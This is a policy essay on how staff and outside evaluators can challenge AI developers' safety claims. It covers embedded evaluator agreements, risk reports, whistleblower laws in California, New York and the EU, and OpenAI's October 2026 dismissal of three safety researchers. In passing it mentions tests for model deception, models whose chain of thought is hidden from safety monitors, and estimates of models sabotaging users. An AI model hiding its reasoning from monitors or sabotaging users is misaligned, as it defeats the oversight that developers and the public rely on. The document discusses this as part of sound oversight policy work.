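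Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six people from METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

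Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. If SecureBio found a false sentence in the chapter, Anthropic could stop it from saying so in public. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

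In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes over redactions. The committee's members will therefore be able to compare the full findings with OpenAI's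 public claims, even if outsiders cannot.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the publication terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affected its conclusions.

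Apollo's terms are much stricter about what employees tell its team. Apollo cannot publish information from those discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also weakens this route for safety staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a third of the test runs had failed, Apollo could publish this only if it found the logs or OpenAI confirmed it.

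Employees may also struggle to reach the assessors in private. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made similar criticisms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers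 thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

OpenAI's arrangements are better suited to testing its models than to publicizing an employee's objection. Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, partly because they give it broader access. The day before the announcement, METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Evaluators can be wrong too, and developers need a chance to answer them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. A developer also chooses its evaluators and may pay for their work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no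 settled way to fund them.

### Risk reports that include employees' views

These remedies all begin with a particular sentence that somebody thinks is wrong, whereas Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes routinely publishing the evidence and staff views before anyone objects. A risk report would collect the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, security failures and broken commitments, along with interviews with relevant employees about the current dangers and what they expect from future models. Its writers would not have to conclude how large the risk is.

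The alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Redwood Research worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will stop looking for evidence that it isn't. That pressure would be worse because a company would probably go ahead with the model even if it could not make a good case. A report that sets out the strongest arguments on both sides could still play down the danger, but its writers would at least have the job of finding evidence of it.

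Redwood Research also wants outside experts with no financial stake in the company to check its work. They would review every redaction against a published policy and say whether the company had removed key evidence of risk. The company could respond before publication. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports already include some of this. For the pilot report, METR interviewed key employees and received internal documents. For a later report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But an evaluator uses staff interviews to form its own judgment, and readers do not necessarily learn how many employees disagreed with the company.

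The main objection to the proposal is that it asks too little of developers. If a company must make a safety case and fails, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, but if it only has to report evidence, it can look for little, find little and continue. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but it expects them to write bad safety cases if required to make them, and doubts that exposing a bad case would trigger strong action. It suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it. This also seems better for safety staff, who would have a specific argument to dispute and a place to publish their objections.

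People may also say less when they know an outsider will publish what they say. Redwood Research accepts that a company might share less information internally if embedded outsiders could put it in an unflattering report. Employees might be just as guarded in an interview if the company will read their answers. The outside reviewers could collect the answers themselves and publish them without names, grouped so that nobody can identify a member of a small team.

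The company would also have to publish how many people declined to answer. Suppose reviewers ask 60 safety staff whether the system card fairly describes the risks, and 40 reply, of whom nine say no. The company could report that 31 of 40 respondents, or 78%, agreed with the card. But the true level of disagreement among all 60 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 20 disagreed, to 48%, if all of them did. A high refusal rate would itself be a reason for the board to ask why staff declined.

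## Protecting the person who objects

Some staff who decline to answer such a survey will fear retaliation from their employer. A company retaliates when it punishes someone for raising a concern, for example by threatening to take away their shares, suing them over a confidentiality agreement, moving them to other work or dismissing them. Contracts and the law give objectors some protection, but little in the case of the engineer and the missing caveat.

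### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until spring 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Such an agreement can forbid criticism that is true and reveals nothing confidential, so a former tester could break it by saying that a published system card was wrong.

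William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned that February, signed OpenAI's exit terms to keep the right to sell his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke out about Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign when he left in April. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take equity back from employees who criticised it.

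Saunders was not fully reassured. He told TIME in June 2024 that he might never get access to equity worth millions because he had given the interview. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees could generally sell only when the company arranged a sale, and it had not said whether it would exclude critics. A company can therefore punish critics by keeping them out of these sales, without cancelling their shares. A promise to protect vested equity should also give critics the same chance to sell as everyone else.

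### The Right to Warn letter

That month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested pay.
- Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
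- The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Saunders, one of the signatories, explained how the principles would work in practice, mostly through an invented company called AICorp (*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). In a good version of AICorp's process, an anonymous report goes to all the directors, a relevant regulator and a technical expert in government at the same time, so no single recipient can bury it. A phone line to one director would be a poor substitute, because the director can tell who is calling and may want to keep embarrassing news quiet.

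AICorp could also encourage its staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, including its faults. The posts would be worthless if managers quietly reprimanded anyone who posted bad news. Saunders also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss an employee for a research paper that uses only public information to criticise the AI industry.

Employees can misbehave in these examples too. One uses the monthly posts to complain about her manager. Another puts unrelated intellectual property into the anonymous form, hoping it will leak. In the example for the last principle, an employee called Eve reports a concern, waits the 30 days AICorp allows for a reply, hears nothing and then talks to a reporter, disclosing as little as possible. Saunders approves of this, but not of an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing company secrets. Thirty days is too long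 to wait over a system card. Under the ten-day procedure proposed earlier, Eve could speak after two weeks.

Saunders distinguishes confidential information, which is anything about the company that isn't public, from trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy its systems. The fact that a third of the engineer's test runs failed is confidential but hardly a trade secret, so the third principle would let the engineer disclose it. Most companies would object, and so would some employees. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that safety work there depended on everyone knowing that colleagues would "keep their confidences", and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation".

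The objection has some force for a correction channel because the channel depends on people writing down their doubts. An engineer who expects to see a half-finished note in a newspaper may stop taking notes. But Achiam's argument also relies on managers acting on what staff tell them in confidence, and the signatories doubted that they would. The objection is also weaker because the signatories asked staff to use an adequate internal process first, where one exists.

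The letter covers "risk-related concerns", which Saunders defines as arguments that a system is causing or could cause harm. A badly described test might not count if nobody thinks the model is dangerous. A company that adopts the letter's principles should add misleading public safety claims to the concerns they cover.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California has long protected any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to fix the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, added the ban, described earlier, on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

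The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the ban to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The penalty clause names only large developers and sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

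This ban doesn't cover what a company says about its models' risks if all of those models fall below the computing threshold, however many people use them. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That list may have grown since.

Together with the older law, the ban legally protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a misleading statement about catastrophic risk to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a first. The employee needs only reasonable cause and does not have to be right.

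An earlier version of the bill would have done more for honest disputes. It protected any employee who reported a developer's "false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk", even if the report did not identify a breach of law, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Late amendments added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California State Assembly. The final law protects an employee who reports a misleading statement only if they reasonably believe it breaks the Act. An engineer who attributes the missing caveat to honest editing may therefore have no protection.

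An internal challenge would strengthen the engineer's position. If the company repeated the sentence after seeing the log, it would have more difficulty arguing that the statement was reasonable. A dated record of the challenge would also help the engineer show reasonable cause, which is one reason to let objectors keep a copy of what they filed, without the confidential attachments.

### Covered employees and the anonymous channel

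SB 53 gives extra rights to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model, if this causes harm. The definition might cover everyone who works on information security, or only a small team that studies catastrophic risk, and the courts may have to decide. It does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, and it does not mention former employees.

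Under SB 53, covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. The Act also does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent, so it does not clearly protect an employee who takes a disputed system card to a journalist.

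Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel described earlier, with monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The channel gives safety staff a legal route to the board, which most of them lacked before.

However, the Act requires only a "reasonable" process, which is vague. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company might put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom staff might want to report. The Act does not forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy when only a few people ran the test. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so someone could use it properly, lose their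 anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company punished them.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees and ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. In deciding on the order, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The state labour commissioner can also fine the employer up to $10,000, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that such a fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A public trial in which the company had to explain its reasons for acting against the employee would probably be a stronger deterrent.

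### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk closely resembles California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The penalty is also capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

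New York employees already have a broader general whistleblower law than Californians. It covers contractors and protects reports of lawbreaking or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A danger to one person can qualify, which is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)).

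Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and, unlike SB 53, relatives who might face retaliation over a report. A worker can go to a regulator without trying the company first. Going to the press is usually protected only if earlier reports led to no proper action, or if there is an imminent danger to the public, a risk of retaliation or little prospect that the authorities will act. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for properly justified reasons.

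These strong protections apply only to reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act punishes companies that give regulators misleading information, but it has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's safety. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which might help in an unusual case. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably get little protection from it.

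The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes some whistleblower protections.

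Sayidali and colleagues think the bill's danger test is its best feature, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They say most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that Illinois has similar wording, and they advised California to protect reports of danger.

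If the current Congress ends in early January without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and many have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That may help, although the bill already had support from both parties and has not passed.

### A misleading press statement that breaks no law

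None of these laws protects an employee merely for telling the company, or anyone else, that a lawful press statement is wrong. The table shows how close each law comes to doing so.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has protection | When a dispute over a lawful statement might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Any employee | The employee reasonably but wrongly believes the statement is illegal |
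| SB 53's extra protections | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The same, or the facts behind the statement reveal a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees and contractors | The facts reveal a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force for the AI Act since August | Workers, contractors, former staff and some people connected to them | The statement defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
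| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former employees and contractors | The facts reveal a substantial and specific danger to the public |

The danger tests help some objectors. If a company tells hospitals that a model checks drug doses reliably and a tester knows that it doesn't, the tester is reporting a danger as well as a false claim. The engineer's case is harder, because the engineer can show only that the test was faulty and that nobody knows whether the model helps attackers. Under New York's law, the engineer would have to argue that releasing a model without knowing this is itself a specific danger.

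A company has to fill this gap with its own rules, which should protect more than reports of broken company policy. Bullock and Arnold warn that a whistleblower law limited to such reports would discourage companies from adopting strict policies, since every extra promise would give staff something else to report. A company's own rules could create the same incentive. It would be simpler to protect anyone who uses the correction channel honestly, whatever the panel decides about the sentence.

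### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three worked on safety and had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety researchers read these steps to catch misbehaviour. The three feared that new model designs would hide more of this reasoning.

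On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

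The security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI's first statement said that three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). After the researchers published a letter, the company said it had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken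 its policies more than once.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They gave these accounts of their own cases:

- Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep reasoning readable, and had removed company secrets before sharing his version.
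- Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. He said he was told only that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Wang said the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and did not share it.

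OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved tool, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access in itself, so outsiders can't be sure what she did wrong. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in The Information's article.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. A company whose secret designs have appeared in the press has good reason to investigate. OpenAI had also tolerated much criticism. Korbak had posted publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies had signed the summer's letter on slowing development. Many others who criticised OpenAI still work there, so criticism alone can't explain why it chose these three.

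The lack of written reasons counts against OpenAI. Its wish to keep employment matters private explains why it would not publish the reasons, but not why it would withhold them from the people it dismissed. Balesni called the dismissal "pretextual" and invited the company to put any specific concern in writing. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because neither side can show what the researchers did or did not send.

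In their letter, the three said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Korbak said that people still at OpenAI were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. These are dismissed employees' accounts of what they heard from friends, and nobody has published a survey. But uncertainty alone could make employees this cautious, because those who don't know which act got their colleagues fired may avoid every act that could have been the reason.

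On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman asking OpenAI not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Democrats were then in the minority and could not force the company to reply, but committees they lead will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

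Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August, did not mention those warnings. The two employees could have spotted the omission if they had seen the reply. An employee who complained about it would need protection even if every sentence in the reply was true.

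### Confidentiality rules that staff can follow

OpenAI says its policies were clear, and the researchers say they followed normal practice. A written rule could have settled at least part of the disagreement. The table compares vague wording with wording that an employee and an investigator would interpret the same way.

| Question | Vague rule | Clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may I talk to? | "Approved third parties" | A list of named people, including anyone the evaluator hires, with start and end dates |
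| What may I share? | "Nothing sensitive" | Anything relevant to the evaluation, except listed subjects |
| How may I talk to them? | "Appropriate tools" | The shared company workspace and one named app; no disappearing messages |
| What if I'm unsure? | "Use good judgment" | A named official replies in writing within one working day, and staff may rely on the answer |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is already a fairly good answer to the second question. According to the Journal, the company told employees they should share information with METR, except in categories it thought likely to leak, such as model architecture. Employees can follow a short list of forbidden subjects much more easily than a ban on anything sensitive.

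The list would have helped in the Korbak case if it had named Greenblatt when METR hired him. Under the last rule, Balesni would have had written permission that stated its limits. If he had then shared something outside those limits, OpenAI could have pointed to the sentence he broke. Wang's case needs a different rule, under which an employee who promptly reports an accidental access faces no discipline for it and the company must close the access within a few days.

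A company may reasonably have clear rules that forbid things, such as discussing unreleased designs with outsiders or using personal phones for work. The researchers might not have liked such rules, but they could have complied with them or openly argued for changing them. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff deal with auditors. A company that tightens a rule should announce the new wording and apply it only to later conduct, because the three researchers were partly arguing about norms that may have changed while they were following them.

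Every version needs two exceptions. Staff must be able to make protected reports to regulators, as California law already requires, and to show their evidence to whoever runs the correction channel. The second exception matters most when the disputed claim concerns a trade secret. An employee who thought Pachocki's word "confused" was itself misleading could not have explained why to METR without describing the architecture. Such a dispute would have to go to a board member and a technical adviser with permission to see the design.

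OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research requires Apollo to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. The rule is clear enough that nobody could break it by accident, but it also prevents anyone from raising a concern privately. A better rule would approve in advance a small group of evaluators whom any member of the safety staff may contact without telling a manager, on any subject outside the forbidden list.

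### Proving why a company dismissed someone

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for objecting. They usually have another reason, which may be true. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Sayidali and colleagues). In 2024 it reportedly dismissed two researchers from its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). Outsiders can't tell from these cases alone whether the company punished dissent or dealt with ordinary misconduct by people who also dissented.

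The result of a retaliation case often depends on who has to prove the motive. If the employee must prove that the company acted because of the objection, the company can win by saying little, because it holds the emails, the investigation file and the records of how it treated everyone else. SB 53 splits the burden of proof. The employee must show that the protected activity was more likely than not a contributing factor, even if not the main one. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

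"Would have" is a stricter test than "could have". Suppose a tester files a challenge in March, and in April the company finds that the tester used an unapproved messaging app. Its policy allows dismissal for this, so it could have dismissed the tester even without the challenge. But if it had only warned others for the same breach, it would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed the tester.

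Here is an invented example. Fifty employees used the app, ten of the fifty had filed challenges, and the company dismissed three people for using it, all of them from the ten. If it had chosen three of the fifty at random, the chance of picking only objectors would have been

(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.6%

This does not prove retaliation, because companies don't choose at random. The three may have sent design documents, while the others did something minor, such as arranging lunch. But only the company can show this, and it should have to. A panel should also check that the company has not left out of the comparison people whose cases weaken its explanation.

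It is unclear how SB 53 would apply to the three researchers. They probably count as covered employees, and OpenAI was the only company the Institute for Law & AI identified as a large frontier developer. But the Act does not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. The researchers' argument would be stronger if they relied on the concerns they raised inside the company about models that hide their reasoning, and could show reasonable cause to believe that those models posed a catastrophic danger. A court might not accept this argument. If it did, and found that those concerns had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence of a breach of trust.

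A company could adopt SB 53's test for its own correction channel and extend it to people the Act leaves out, such as contractors and staff who dispute lawful statements. Its rule might say that if the company dismisses, demotes or reassigns someone within a year of a challenge, it must:

- give the person written reasons, with the rule and the conduct in question, within two working days
- send the evidence to an arbitrator whom both sides accept
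- keep paying the person, and let their equity vest, until the arbitrator decides
- prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the challenge

The developer could suspend someone's access to its systems in the meantime, for example if it suspected them of leaking. Some employees who expect to lose their jobs might file a weak challenge to get a year's protection. That risk looks modest, since a manager who had already recorded the poor work or the breach could easily meet the standard. Managers without such records would find it harder, but they should not dismiss people without them anyway.

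Civil servants have statutory protection that private employees lack, and a company policy is a poor substitute because the company can rewrite it at any time. Promises of protection therefore belong in the employment contract, which an employee can enforce. Many American contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never learn what the company did. The federal bill would bar companies from imposing arbitration clauses on whistleblowers before a dispute arises. A developer could drop these clauses now and let the employee choose between a quick private ruling and a public trial.

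## Where the comparison between government agencies and private AI developers fails

A private company can't fully copy the government's job protection or some other parts of the government model, because much of that model depends on institutions outside the agency and an AI developer has no equivalent for several of them. The table compares government agencies and AI developers on paper.

| Feature | Federal agency | Private AI developer | Nearest substitute |
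|---|---|---|---|
| Job security | Most career staff lose their jobs only for cause and can appeal | Most US staff work at will, so the employer needs no reason | Contract terms that require written reasons and an arbitrator |
| Outside investigator | An inspector general with legal access to records | None unless the company invites one | An embedded evaluator with a right to publish |
| Congress | Sets the budget and questions officials | Can subpoena the company but does not fund it | Conditions in government contracts |
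| Records | Anyone can request them | Outsiders mostly depend on lawsuits and leaks | A public log of challenges and corrections |
| Errors spotted by outsiders | The Information Quality Act lets affected people ask for a correction | No general right | Opening the channel to customers and researchers |
| Duty | To the public | To shareholders, sometimes with a stated public benefit | A charter provision |
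| Staff's money | A salary | A salary and shares | Cash pay for evaluators |
| Competitors | Almost none | Rivals can exploit an admission | The same correction rules for every developer |

Secrecy is probably the difference that matters most for a correction channel. In government, a journalist or a scientist at another institution can use public records to find an error that every insider missed. Giving an AI developer's test logs to a regulator would not make them public in the same way, because freedom of information law exempts the trade secrets that companies give to agencies. If no employee or evaluator challenges an error in a system card, it will probably go uncorrected.

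Competition also discourages corrections. If one developer publishes its corrections and its rivals publish none, its models will look less safe than theirs. NOAA had political reasons to avoid admitting a mistake about Hurricane Dorian, but it wasn't competing with another weather service for customers.

Directors of private companies owe a duty to shareholders, but American courts give them wide freedom to decide what serves a company in the long run, and that freedom easily covers making accurate safety claims. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a member of the public misled by a false safety claim cannot.

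### Fewer settled standards

Weather forecasters get frequent and unambiguous feedback. If they announce a 30% chance of rain on a thousand days, they can check whether it rained on about 300 of them. In the Dorian dispute, the storm's path settled within days whether Alabama was in danger.

AI safety staff rarely get an answer like that. If a risk report puts the chance that a model will sabotage its users below 0.1% a year, then by the rule of three, supporting that figure from experience alone would take about 3,000 model-years without an incident. A developer with ten models in use would need 300 years. The evidence therefore has to come from tests and arguments, and competent people disagree about both.

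AI developers have not even agreed on when to test their models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the science of evaluating AI models "still nascent" and compares three companies' rules at the time. OpenAI's called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. A 64-fold increase would have triggered six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. None of the three could point to an outside standard that justified its threshold.

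A company's channel will therefore handle more disputes about judgement than an agency's would, and will publish more attached dissents. Hastings-Woodhouse, who was designing safeguards for a hypothetical government AI project, argues that a dissent channel should resolve concerns and not merely report them. This is right for a disputed number, but when staff disagree about how far results from ten prompts generalise to all possible prompts, resolving the dispute may only mean that somebody senior picks a side, and publishing the disagreement would be more honest.

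### Paying evaluators in cash

What testers stand to lose can influence results that depend on their judgement. Many employees of AI companies receive a large part of their pay in shares. If a tester owns $2 million of them, and honestly reporting "we could not rule out the danger" would delay a launch and cut the share price by 3%, that report would cost the tester $60,000. Even a tester who isn't corrupt can then read an ambiguous log in the company's favour without consciously deciding to.

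US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances, and the FDA generally forbids its staff to own shares in companies it regulates. Evaluators who own shares in the AI developer they work for have a similar conflict of interest. The developer could pay them in cash instead, or make them swap their shares for a fund that tracks the whole market.

The best argument for shares is that they make a warning more believable. An evaluator who stands to lose a lot of money by raising an alarm is obviously serious. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who is paid as they are, and might dismiss cash-paid evaluators as outsiders who want the company to fail. The opposing view is that a company shouldn't need such signals, because its response to a risk estimate ought to follow from rules it set in advance. That is true of a well-run company,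 but the debate is partly about what to do in companies that are not well run.

A hypothetical example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 100 evaluators paid in cash and 100 who hold shares each find a real danger. Of those paid in cash, 90 report it and managers believe half of them, so the company acts on 45 reports. Only 60 of the shareholders report it, but managers believe 80% of them, so the company acts on 48. If only 50 shareholders reported it, the company would act on 40, fewer than with cash. Nobody has published measurements of either rate, so choosing between cash and shares means guessing whether silence or disbelief is the bigger problem.

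For a correction channel, silence seems a bigger problem than insincere objections. The panel checks a public claim against the record, so it has little need to know how sincere the objector is, but it can't act until someone objects.

A leading developer can afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of shares. Replacing $600,000 a year in shares for each of 100 evaluators would take $60 million. It is harder to decide who counts as an evaluator. The executives who approve a release usually own far more shares than the testers, so paying only testers in cash leaves the larger conflict of interest in place. Researchers who move between building models and testing them would have to change their pay each time, and might avoid testing. Some people have suggested paying evaluators a large prize if they turn out to be right. That would exclude anyone without savings, and it would never reward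 a person whose warning prevented the accident.

### Executive Order 14303

The government side of the comparison has changed a good deal since the 2023 framework. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). Its stated reason is that agencies had used science in misleading ways and lost the public's trust. It gives three main examples:

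- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) let a teachers' union edit its pandemic guidance on reopening schools.
- The fisheries service relied on a worst-case forecast for right whales that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned the result.
- Agencies used an extreme scenario for future coal burning when they estimated the effects of climate change.

These complaints, much like those NASA's scientists made in the 2000s, are about official claims that went further than the evidence or that outsiders had shaped. Several of the order's rules would also help a scientist who wants to add a missing caveat. Employees' communications must match the results of the analysis and convey its uncertainty. Revised policies should provide for dissenting views and protect employees from attempts to suppress alternative opinions.

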